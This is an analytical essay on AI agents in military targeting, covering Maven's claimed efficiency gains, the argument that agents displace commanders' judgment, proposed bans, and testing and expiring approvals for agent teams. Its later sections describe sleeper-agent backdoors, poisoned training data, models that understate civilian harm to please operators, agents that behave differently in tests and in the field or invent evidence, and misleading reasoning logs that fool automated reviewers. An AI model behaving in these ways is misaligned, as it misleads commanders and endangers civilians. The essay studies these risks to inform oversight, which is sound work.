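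Doing the same work with one percent of the staff would be a very large gain. But Probasco was studying how the Army developed the system, and she deliberately left out details of its use. She does not define "performance" or give an error rate for either cell. The program's leaders judged progress by how efficient targeting was. By such a measure, a cell that handled as many targets as the Iraq cell but misidentified twice as many could still be rated its equal.

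The exercises also differed from the war. In 2023, the Corps used its software to detect training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada, where mislabelling a truck would not have killed a family, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. At least 21 companies contributed to the system, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers, but Probasco does not say whether the 20 people included those engineers. The two cells operated about 20 years apart, so some of the gain probably came from better satellites, computers and networks.

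The version of Maven that Probasco describes combined image recognition with software that passed requests up the chain of command, so the comparison is not evidence about language-model agents either. CSIS repeats her passage word for word, so its account does not independently confirm the result.

Her interviews do offer some support for keeping people in charge. Soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm perform worse, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall.

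### Tenfold, then fivefold

CSIS describes the first day of strikes on Iran, which hit more than 1,000 targets, as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. This implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, but CSIS does not name the campaign or study behind it. The number of targets struck also depends on the supply of aircraft, missiles and prepared targets.

The fivefold claim comes from an anonymous National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official quoted in Manson's book. The official said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) reports, from an interview with Manson, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. The US military struck far fewer targets in Iran, about 340 a day on average. The gap could mean that staff rejected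 most candidates or that they never needed the full capacity.

Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, offered a third measure. He told a conference that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes in a single exercise, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

None of the three comparisons includes accuracy, which matters more as volume grows. If a command handled 100 targets a day and misidentified 2 percent of them, it would make two errors a day. A new system with half that error rate would make 50 errors a day at 5,000 targets.

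An Air Force experiment measured the quality of plans as well as the speed of producing them, but it did not cover threat identification. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, its third experiment on human-machine teaming, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best machine solutions reached 97 percent. This compares the best machine results with typical human ones, so it probably overstates the usual difference. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

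The previous experiment, DASH 2, gave a more modest result. ExecutiveGov reports that software from two partners produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to 90 percent. The software produced about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a commander could read during a battle, so the commander would have to rely on the software or a large staff to discard most of them.

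### What unaided people get wrong

Supporters also point out that people misidentify targets even when no software is involved. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike killed 10 civilians, and Maven had no part in it. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire strike in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human."

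Nobody has shown that software would have prevented these human errors. Image recognition can correctly label a car and the people around it without showing whether the driver plans an attack. A machine can also do worse than a human. In Maven's early days in Somalia, its detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus, and special operators disconnected it for a while because they found it useless.

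Kraus also describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. This supports a more modest claim, that people and software miss different things. If screeners miss 20 percent of hidden people, the software misses 30 percent, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 6 percent. However, people must then check the software's false alarms as well as their own. Since supporters propose to give the commander an agent rather than replace the commander, the useful test would compare people with and without the software on the same cases.

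### The argument from competition

Some supporters think the United States has little choice. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls AI adoption "a race", as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. Gen. Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it began helping Ukraine, told Manson that America's adversaries would make the choice for it.

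Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) applies the argument to Europe. It describes a hypothetical crisis over Narva, an Estonian town on the Russian border. Russia uses sabotage, cyber operations and disinformation to obscure what is happening, and seizes ground before the NATO allies can agree on a response. Each ally has part of the information, at its own level of classification, and staff must reconcile the parts by hand. Scale AI argues that agents could do this quickly enough for the alliance to respond before Russia's gains became hard to reverse.

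Manson suspects that fear of China's military AI was "invented a little bit" to justify America's pursuit of it, because US documents discussed the idea before Chinese ones did. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official who interviewed her, said the United States often cites an adversary's plans for a weapon and then fields it first. Even so, he made a qualified case for the technology, arguing that drones have helped Ukraine stay independent and that AI might help Taiwan hold out against an invasion for an extra month or two.

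An opponent's use of AI is a good reason to want faster warning, but it doesn't show that any particular system works. Urgency can also make it harder to find out whether one does. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the Pentagon now treats barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Scale AI concedes that standard measures of AI reliability are still immature.

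The competitive argument also conflicts with the rest of the case. Agents help the captain of the warship by leaving more time to think. But if the side that acts first wins, the captain should act sooner instead of using that time to think, and the person who approves the action becomes the slowest part of the system. Donahue seems to accept that this leads to automation, since he told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

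### What happens to the time saved

Critics worry that commands will spend the saved time on more strikes instead of more thought. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts spend 97 percent of their time gathering information and 3 percent analyzing it. Suppose a cell spends 100 hours on a batch of targets in that proportion, and software cuts the gathering to about 10 hours. The batch now takes about 13 hours. The cell could spend the other 87 hours on analysis, giving each target about 30 times as much thought, or it could process nearly eight batches in the original 100 hours with no more thought per target than before.

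When the volume of targets is high enough, staff have less time to think about each one. If the tenfold and fivefold gains multiply, the same staff would handle 50 batches in 100 hours, or one every two hours. Analysis alone used to take three hours, so even if gathering the data took no time, staff would have to spend less time on analysis. Cukor's figures are rough, and software may speed up the analysis too, but the time available per target would still fall.

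Much of the public evidence concerns the volume of targets. With Maven's help, the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In a cell of 20 people, each decision would then get 72 seconds of one person's time. Kraus warns that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check targets is already eroding.

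Supporters can reply that the Army's goal, in Probasco's words, covers "choosing and dismissing targets". A thousand decisions could include 950 rejections, many of which take only a few seconds. More strikes may also be what a defender needs, for example against an invading armoured column. The commander can decide how to use the time, by limiting the number of targets per reviewer or by requiring a longer review when civilians may be present. The 18th Airborne Corps had a separate review for sensitive targets, which it completed within two hours in an exercise.

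This reply works best when the opponent sets the pace. Faster agents on the warship do not cause more boats to approach, so the captain gains time. In a planned air campaign, the command sets its own pace, and faster software lets it lengthen the target list. Whether each target then gets more thought depends on the commander's orders and on how many strikes political leaders demand.

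## The case that agents take over human judgment

The case for agents depends on a commander still making the decisions. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in an April 2026 preprint that agents can leave the commander very little to decide. She objects to using agents built on language models to fuse data or manage a battle when lives are at stake, but not to military AI in general. She accepts that people can usefully supervise simpler tools, such as object recognition in an attack drone. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and no published reply seems to have appeared yet.

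Her argument has four steps:

1. When agents fuse data, they choose which evidence to gather, what it means and how to pursue the commander's goal.
2. Those choices often explain why a force struck one target and not another.
3. Human judgment counts only if it helps to explain and justify the outcome.
4. A person who approves the agents' result therefore does not exercise the judgment that international proposals require.

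### Which truck holds the hostage

In Davidovic's example, a commander thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells the system, in plain language, to find out which. The agent finds a little blue in the images from three cameras, consistent with the hostage's clothing, and replies with a probable answer and its reasons. Davidovic argues that older software could not do this, because someone would have had to program a search for hostages before the mission.

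She doesn't develop the example further, so these details are invented. There are five trucks, one of them certainly carries the hostage, and the agent outputs "truck 3, 70 percent".

The commander said nothing about clothing, but the agent decided that the blue patch was a sign of the hostage and not a tarpaulin. It also decided that two armed men on truck 5 were unimportant. Davidovic calls this "feature interpretation". Such interpretation also makes the system harder to understand, because a language model can interpret the same scene differently on another run.

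The agent also chose where to look. It sent the only available drone over trucks 1, 2 and 3, then judged that it had seen enough. It could have checked the last two trucks or asked the commander whether there was time to wait. In older systems, designers fix the confidence level below which the software must consult a person. An agent with initiative, as Davidovic describes it, can decide for itself when to consult one. Even if its code includes a rule about when to ask, a language model may have to judge whether the rule applies.

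"Find out which one" could serve a plan for a rescue or a strike. A rescue team would have a 70 percent chance of reaching the right truck. If the commander instead wants to strike the other four trucks, there is a 30 percent chance that the hostage is on one of them. An agent that assumes a rescue might reasonably stop searching at 70 percent, but stopping there would be reckless before a strike. Agents break a goal into sub-goals and reorder them as events change, and Davidovic worries that they may lose track of the commander's intent as they do so.

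Memory can also change the answer. Suppose the agent recorded last week that the shade of some trees made a blue jacket look grey. It now counts a greyish patch on truck 3 as blue. An observer who saw the agent ignore a similar patch on another day could not easily tell whether it had remembered something useful or made a mistake.

According to Davidovic, these choices transfer two kinds of authority to the agent. Epistemic authority, as she uses the term, is the right and duty to form the beliefs behind a decision, such as the belief that the hostage is on truck 3. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices with moral or legal weight, such as the choice to treat 70 percent as enough. The commander sees a truck number, a percentage and a sentence about blue clothing, but may not see that nobody looked closely at trucks 4 and 5.

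Designers can take back some of this authority by having an ordinary program block the drone tool until a person approves each flight, which leaves the language model no rule to interpret. It is harder to take back the job of interpreting what might indicate a hostage, because nobody can list every possible sign in advance, which is why an agent is used.

### What explains a strike

Suppose the commander orders a strike on truck 5 and the hostage dies. The strike would not have happened without the order, but the order alone does not explain why the commander thought truck 5 was safe to hit. Most people would first point to the agent's report that the hostage was probably on truck 3. Davidovic uses "explanation" in this everyday sense. In her view, why, when and how a force strikes a target depends mainly on the purpose of the operation and on data about possible targets and available weapons.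 Agents that fuse data and manage the battle would process both the purpose and the data.

She wants her test to be a minimum that people with different aims could accept. Some want human judgment because they think it makes weapons safer, others because it leaves someone to hold responsible, protects human dignity or keeps institutions stable. She argues that human judgment cannot serve any of these aims if it is missing from the explanation of a strike. This test is more definite than the usual calls for "meaningful human control", which she criticised as vague in an earlier article, according to a summary by PRIO, the Oslo institute where she works.

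The argument's scope depends on how often its second step holds. Data fusion may explain almost everything about a strike on a mobile launcher that agents located an hour earlier, but much less about a strike on a fixed site that planners listed years ago. Without a breakdown of the targets in Iran, outsiders can't tell how much of that campaign the argument would cover if agents had done the fusion.

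The explanation for a strike also depends on the exact question. The agent's report explains why the commander chose truck 5 over truck 3, but not why the commander was willing to strike any truck in a convoy that carried a hostage. If agents propose ten targets and an officer rejects seven because civilians are nearby, the officer's judgment is a large part of why the force struck the other three and spared those seven. If the officer approves all ten without looking at them, the officer's judgment explains almost nothing about the choice of targets.

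The share of recommendations that people reject would therefore be useful evidence. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* criticizes the limited transparency about this figure for Lavender and the Gospel, the Israeli systems used in Gaza. Even a high rejection rate would not fully answer Davidovic's concern, because an officer cannot restore a site that the agents left out.

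### Three ways to keep a person involved

Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. Some decisions made before deployment already count as human control in international discussions. She replies that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and draws on a changing memory can behave so differently from what its developers intended that their intentions no longer explain its actions.

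The strength of this reply depends on why someone wants human judgment. If testers found that an agent identified the right truck in 95 of 100 realistic trials, a commander would have good reason to rely on it, even though no tester had seen this convoy. That might satisfy someone who wants human judgment only for the sake of safety, but it would not satisfy someone who wants a person to answer for the death of this hostage, because the testers made no decision about truck 5.

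Alternatively, people could watch the agents at work. Davidovic grants that real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. But she thinks people cannot follow so many steps in real time, so they would need another AI system to monitor the agents, and that system would have to interpret events too. The human supervisors would also be judging whether the agents were working properly, rather than whether the hostage was on truck 3.

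She may be wrong to assume that every monitor must interpret. A simple program could hold back any answer about the convoy until a sensor had covered all five trucks. It would have caught the gap in the hostage search without a language model. But fixed checks answer only part of her objection, because they would not have caught a tarpaulin mistaken for a jacket.

The most familiar objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with a comparison. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor files charges in good faith, and the suspect turns out to be innocent. We would explain the error by what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor made the final decision.

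The comparison works because the missing video would have settled the case. If the officer had left out only some parking tickets, the prosecutor's own reasoning would still explain the charge. So a filter can take over a decision, but it doesn't always. Davidovic could answer that the commander can't tell which kind of omission has occurred.

Her complaint also differs from the common one that reviewers are rushed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites press reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged. Twenty minutes would be a clear improvement, but the prosecutor could have studied the file for a week without finding the alibi. Extra time helps only if the reviewer can see evidence the agents did not present.

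In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026) worries that Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons makes the mere presence of an authorising human look like the main safeguard.

### Human staff also filter

Commanders relied on filtered evidence long before agents existed. A general does not watch the drone video or read every intercept. Staff officers decide which reports matter, combine them and recommend a few options. Even the police officer in Davidovic's comparison is a person filtering evidence. If relying on filtered evidence means that a commander no longer exercises judgment, then commanders had stopped exercising it long before agents.

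Human filtering also goes wrong. In the 2026 war, a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, and many people asked whether AI had chosen the target. Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that later reporting suggested outdated intelligence was the likely cause. Like Davidovic's argument, that explanation places the problem in the information that reached the commander, but it doesn't require an AI agent to have been involved.

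Davidovic does not discuss human staff directly. Her test requires human judgment in the explanation of a strike but does not say that all of it must be the commander's, so a staff officer's judgment can count. A staff officer who drops a report has judged it unimportant. An investigator can ask for the officer's reasons, compare them with the officer's training and orders, and recommend punishment if the officer was negligent. If an agent drops the same report, the investigator may find no person who made that judgment.

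A better record of the agent's work would only partly help. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS, an institute at the Pentagon's National Defense University, considers systems that can trace an output back to its source. It argues that knowing which data an algorithm weighted most heavily does not explain the ethical judgment about whether to act. An investigator might learn from a log that the agent relied on three camera images, but not why 70 percent was enough for a strike.

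Staff officers usually know the purpose of an operation without being told each time, so one of them would probably ask whether the commander meant to rescue the hostage or strike the other trucks. An agent could ask too, but only if its designers had made sure it would.

Davidovic has more difficulty separating agents from older image recognition. In a summary of the paper for BABL AI, an AI auditing company where she is chief ethics officer, she describes older tools as deterministic, with a person deciding in advance what the system should flag or discard. This description fits a rule that sounds an alarm when something crosses a perimeter, but it fits a trained image model less well. People choose the model's categories and label its examples, but no one writes the rule by which it mistakes a bus for a launcher. If that mistake led to a strike, human judgment would be as hard to find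 in the explanation as it is with an agent.

The difference is therefore one of degree, though it may still be large. An image model answers a question set by people, such as whether there is a truck in the picture. An agent also chooses the questions, where to look for answers and when to stop. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief by the political scientist Ingvild Bode, describes a spectrum of ways people and machines share agency, some of which leave more room for people than others. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise describes AI as pushing elements of judgment deeper into the system rather than replacing human decision-making. On either view, a commander who can open the raw images and send the drone back keeps more judgment than one who sees only the label "truck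 3".

Annett and Giordano (2026), of the National Defense University, accept much of the diagnosis but conclude that humans should be more engaged. They argue in *Losing the Loop* that AI which ranks and frames information narrows human judgment and turns the decision-maker into a supervisor. In the second part of the essay, they trace the problem to roles that have changed without any plan. They also note that continuously checking a system uses up some of the time the system saves, so a command in a hurry will be tempted to skip the checks.

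*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, opposes both a general ban on military AI and treating legal compliance as a substitute for judgment. It warns that confidence scores and validation procedures can work as a "moral car wash" for leaders, and argues that commanders should accept full responsibility for the use of force. That rule would settle who answers for the dead hostage, but because it would not give the commander the missing images of trucks 4 and 5, Davidovic could fairly object that it assigns blame without restoring judgment.

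### Better tests instead of a ban

Davidovic concludes that agents of this kind cannot be used justifiably in lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions. Her BABL AI summary describes a ban as the "logical implication" of the argument, but the paper leaves open whether governments should ban such agents in an ideal world.

She thinks a ban is unrealistic. Companies already build and sell agents for similar work, from fraud detection to the design and testing of AI models. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. She thinks language-model agents are the obvious choice for this task. She adds that a ban would be meaningless if no one could enforce it. An inspector would need access to the software to learn whether a language-model agent runs Anduril's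 Lattice, for example, and an update could change the answer.

She proposes four steps instead. Governments should stop treating human approval as the main protection where it cannot work, because doing so distracts them from other measures. They should develop new ways to test agents, including deliberate attacks on the agents and trials with their intended users. They should require technical controls, including parts of the orchestration that no language model interprets. Where they still want human judgment, they should specify its purpose and how far from the final outcome it may be.

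These steps are hard to reconcile with her conclusion. If human judgment is necessary and agents rule it out, better tests will not make the agents acceptable. The proposals make more sense as ways to limit the harm from systems that armed forces will field anyway. They also put her at odds with some other advocates of limits, such as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which wants Congress to require a human in the loop. Davidovic would call that requirement "window dressing" wherever agents had already fused the data.

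### Other reasons to keep agents out

Several groups ask for the halt that Davidovic considers unrealistic, though mostly for reasons other than Davidovic's objection. That objection would remain even if the hostage agent improved until it named the right truck 99 times in 100, because the agent would still be choosing the evidence.

*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for a ban on using generative AI to control, direct or guide any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false outputs it presents as fact. This objection is about reliability, so better technology would probably weaken it and could eventually resolve it. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) also describes language models as unreliable, and says that for the foreseeable future they should likely be "nowhere near a targeting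 decision loop". But it warns against basing the case against them on reliability alone, because that could allow the same use once the models improve. It also raises the concern that people who work alongside an authoritative machine become less able and less willing to act ethically.

Guyot and Moyes (2026) also raise objections that greater accuracy would not resolve. Their paper, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, was written for Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. They argue that target-generating systems treat people en masse as objects to process, and they think individuals have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. Both points apply most clearly to software like Lavender, which scores people, and less to an agent that counts launchers at a garrison. Guyot and Moyes want states to halt AI-driven target recommendations until international rules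 are in place.

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. This is much broader than Davidovic's conclusion, because it could cover image recognition as well as agents. It is also temporary in principle. To end it, states would have to show, among other things, that the systems are predictable and traceable, and that their speed and scale don't exceed what users can think through.

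The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a faster method cannot then cite a lack of time as a reason for not taking them. The argument is stronger for a planned air campaign than for a warship facing an approaching fast boat.

In Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, more than 130 organisations ask states to halt the use of AI in targeting and companies to stop supplying it. The signatories are concerned not only about malfunctions but also that such systems change military operations by making it easy to approve killing quickly and on a large scale. They reject the idea that a human in the loop can prevent this at present. Davidovic also distrusts the human in the loop, but her argument does not depend on how often a force uses agents to approve strikes.

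Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, is among the signatories, though its earlier work asked for less. In *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, which the institute published in 2025, Branka Marijan feared that agents would need people only for a final approval, and that an agent might pursue the wrong goal, or behave well in tests and differently in the field. She proposed building systems that people can oversee, audit and interrupt. Her 2026 article asks governments to give commanders the training, time and authority to question what AI recommends. This assumes that commanders can recover their judgment under better conditions, but Davidovic doubts they can once agents have chosen the evidence.

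Campaigns against autonomous weapons may not cover these agents. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reported that the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their call for bans and restrictions on such weapons in August 2026. An agent that identifies a truck for an officer to strike is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because the officer still decides whether to fire. Stop Killer Robots, which originally worked only on autonomous weapons, has since widened its mandate to include targeting and decision-support systems.

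## The case for fielding agents only within tested limits

Some researchers would let a force use a team of agents for a defined task, such as labelling vessels in one strait, if testers had established where the team works and where it fails. A named person would answer for the team's use, and permission to use it could lapse. These researchers would not ban agents from lethal operations altogether, but they also would not rely on a commander's approval to make them safe.

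Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the policy argument in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They think such systems can help commanders and do not ask for a ban. In their example, a target is about to move, and an analyst asks for strike options that use only forces already in the area. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of the harm to civilians. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

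### How the system in the memo could fail

The estimate of civilian harm could be wrong for several reasons. An opponent could have corrupted the model's training data, or could feed false signals to the sensors during the operation. The model might have learned to produce the answers operators want, and so underestimate harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Its training might also have rewarded something slightly different from what commanders want. For example, a system rewarded for confirmed targets could learn to select minor ones that are easy to confirm.

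Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but turn against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Research suggests this behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of safety if an opponent may have had access to the model.

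The list also covers the people who use the system, who may check its output too little, accept whatever matches their expectations, or lose the skill to do the analysis themselves. Researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments with advanced models, but the memo gives no figures for how often they would occur in a military system.

The authors make four recommendations:

1. The Pentagon should designate one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. People should review every such target at each stage, lawyers should review the systems, and the systems should keep readable records of their reasoning.
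2. It should fund research on reliability and security, including trials on simulated "military ranges" that put the systems under time pressure.
3. It should set purchasing standards, so that the systems it buys resist manipulation and reliably follow their commanders' intent.
4. It should train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise the failures.

An officer who must answer for an engagement has a strong reason to ask what the testers found. The memo does not specify what their results would have to show. No test can establish that a system "reliably follows intent" until someone specifies the mission, the conditions and the error rate the force will accept.

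### Claims, evidence and the link between them

Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, made up of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and an argument linking the two. The following example uses invented figures and the maritime team described earlier.

The claim is that the team of agents labels fewer than 1 in 200 warships as fishing boats in one strait, in daylight, with radar and cameras working. In 600 trials with warships, the team never made this mistake. If the true error rate were 1 in 200, 600 trials would pass without an error only about 5 percent of the time, so the result supports the claim fairly well.

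The calculation assumes that the 600 test warships resemble those in the strait, that the trials are independent, and that the team at sea behaves like the team in the test. If the testers had run 20 situations 30 times each, and the outcome depended almost entirely on the situation, they would have about 20 independent trials instead of 600. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 14 percent.

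*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, lists what the case's main claim should specify: the model version, the tools, the operating conditions, who holds authority and how much risk is acceptable. The case should also state which changes or observations would require a new test.

Richard and colleagues separate testing a system from deciding to field it. Testers can report an error rate, but a different authority decides whether that rate is acceptable, and it also weighs military need, cost and schedule. Richard and colleagues worry most about the argument from test results to performance in use. A test team can run hundreds of trials and satisfy every procedure without giving the commander much information about how the system will perform at sea.

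### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues looked for where the argument fails by reading 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, most of them from American, British and NATO bodies. They extracted 240 testing practices, including only those whose source explained what the testers examined, at which stage of the system's life and against what criterion. They then examined the assumptions about the system under test that underlie each practice. They also interviewed a dozen specialists in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy.

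They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups, all of which agents weaken.

| Group | What established tests assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents combine tools into plans that nobody listed, and the order of steps can matter |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose their own sources during the task |
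| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | New tools and agents can join after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow, and memory links one trial to another |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without any declared change |
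| Stability | The objective stays the same | Agents set sub-goals and change priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's output, written during the task, becomes another's input |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents act fast, change over time and delegate to one another |

Testers have never been able to try every behaviour of a complex system, and Richard and colleagues do not expect them to. Established methods test a sample of cases, which requires some confidence that those cases resemble the untested ones.

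### Two reassignments that look alike

One of their scenarios shows how sampling can fail. An agentic system tracks the units in a theatre of operations and recommends where each should go. One recommendation would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other would move the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, and leave the attacking force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

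Testers commonly use equivalence partitioning, in which they group cases they expect a system to handle the same way and try one from each group. Both recommendations are unit reassignments, so they fall into one group. If the testers pick the one about the maintenance unit, the system passes without anyone examining the recommendation that could lose the battle.

A tester who anticipated this danger could put screening units in a separate group. But the same problem would arise with the only bridging unit, or with two moves that are each harmless but together leave a road unguarded. These cases are hard to test for because the danger depends on the timing and purpose of the attack, and the label "unit reassignment" includes neither. If 20 units can each take any of 10 tasks, there are 10²⁰ possible allocations, but that number alone isn't the obstacle, since ordinary software also has far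 more possible inputs than anyone can try.

### New memory, same version number

Suppose testers approve version 3.2 of the warships' shared-picture system while the memory that passes from one watch to the next is empty. Three weeks later, that memory holds 4,000 observations and conclusions, including the mistaken conclusion that vessels with a certain engine noise are always trawlers. The system now monitors those vessels less closely than it did in the test.

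Military practice usually calls for retesting when someone declares a software change. Nobody has changed the software, so the records still show version 3.2 and nobody retests the system. Richard and colleagues conclude that test evidence can go out of date while the records show no change to the system.

### Claims narrow enough to support

Richard and colleagues think the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "the system is safe for command and control". They identify narrower claims that testers could support if the methods mature.

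Developers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the car, and then sample test cases from it. A military force could similarly approve a team of agents for a bounded mission, such as advising on the identity of vessels in one strait in daylight. The comparison with cars is limited because the agents would face an opponent trying to defeat them. An opponent who discovered that the approval covered only daylight would have a reason to move at night.

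Testers can also check how the agents reached their answer. Suppose the aircraft's camera fails, and the agents invent a photograph of nets on a deck and correctly label the vessel a fishing boat. A test that grades only the label would record a success. A tester who read the log of tool calls would find that no photograph existed. The same behaviour could lead the agents to label a warship a fishing boat next time.

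Reading thousands of logs takes a lot of labour, so researchers have tried having language models grade them. Richard and colleagues report that in the first expert-annotated benchmark of these automated judges, none performed well on every type of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. This is also a problem for the reasoning records that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want, because a persuasive account of a bad action can mislead whoever reviews it. Richard and colleagues would use automated judges to pick out logs for closer study, but not to certify a system.

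Another kind of claim covers rules that a conventional program enforces before a consequential action, such as the block on the drone tool in the hostage example. The program might reject the label "harmless" unless two types of sensor had reported in the past 30 minutes, or block any order to move a screening unit on the day of an attack without a named officer's consent. The second rule would have stopped the dangerous reassignment even though the testers never sampled it. But someone would have had to think of the rule first, and a commander's instruction to "protect the main attack" is too vague to translate completely into such rules.

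Finally, testers can measure how much results vary between runs by giving the system the same case many times, with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. They should report each case separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a team of agents succeeds in 90 percent of 1,000 runs spread evenly over ten cases, it might fail occasionally on all ten. It might also succeed every time on nine and fail every time on the tenth, which could be the case with a disguised warship.

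An agent system's results can vary between runs by more than the effect a tester wants to detect. Richard and colleagues cite a comparison of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. Seven of the designs had reported improvements smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A force that doesn't measure this variation could pay for a new arrangement of agents that is no better than the old one.

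### What the study leaves untested

Richard and colleagues relied on descriptions of agents and testing methods, not experiments, to infer that agents would strain those methods, partly because most of the testing literature is older than the agents. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The study covers only public documents, so classified programs and the informal skill of test crews may already fill some of the gaps. The researchers chose their interviewees through personal contacts.

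The study is therefore good evidence of what published methods assume, but much weaker evidence of how far any particular system's performance would depart from its test results. Measuring that would require trials of that system.

Richard and colleagues identify supervision as one of the eight assumptions but do not assess whether people can supervise the system. Assessing this would require experiments with human operators and a stable measure of the system's performance. This gap is serious for a position that relies on an accountable person, because an officer can accept responsibility for a system without being able to control it.

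### When approval runs out

If the system can change after the test, its approval needs an end date. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, requires each authorisation to name the authoriser and give a date and an expiry. It combines reviews at fixed intervals with continuous monitoring, scheduled attempts to defeat the controls, and reassessment after particular events. A reassessment can renew the approval, restrict it or stop the system. The paper presents the benefit of its monitoring scheme as a hypothesis.

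For the team in the strait, a commander might sign an approval that lasts 90 days. It would lapse sooner if the developer replaced the model, if a new agent joined the team, or if the team labelled a warship as a fishing boat. The rule about new agents is based on evidence that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3 percent of a malicious user's requests, but the user got unsafe results 43 percent of the time by combining them. The experiment supports retesting the whole team when an agent joins, but it involved a deliberate attacker and no military system, so it does not show how often a new agent would cause trouble.

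These events would not reveal a slow change in memory. To detect one, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a copy of the system exactly as the testers approved it. Staff would periodically give this copy and the fielded system the same sample of live inputs and compare their answers. For example, staff could replay 100 contacts every week, and the approval would lapse if the two systems disagreed on five or more.

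Whether five disagreements is a sensible limit depends on the variation between runs. If the copies disagree on 2 percent of contacts by chance, they will reach the limit in about 5 percent of the weekly checks, or two or three false alarms a year. If changes in memory have raised the rate to 6 percent, a single check will catch this about 72 percent of the time. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real changes. Richard and colleagues consider choosing such thresholds a main unresolved problem.

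Disagreement also doesn't show which copy is wrong. The fielded copy may have learned something useful about local shipping that the approved copy lacks. The staff would have to examine the contacts on which the two differ.

A lapse need not shut down the whole team. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) sets out a research agenda in which an agent's permissions shrink when the evidence weakens and may expand again when the evidence is restored. In the strait, the team could lose its permission to label vessels "harmless" but still fetch radar images for the watch officer. The commander could restore the permission after a successful new test.

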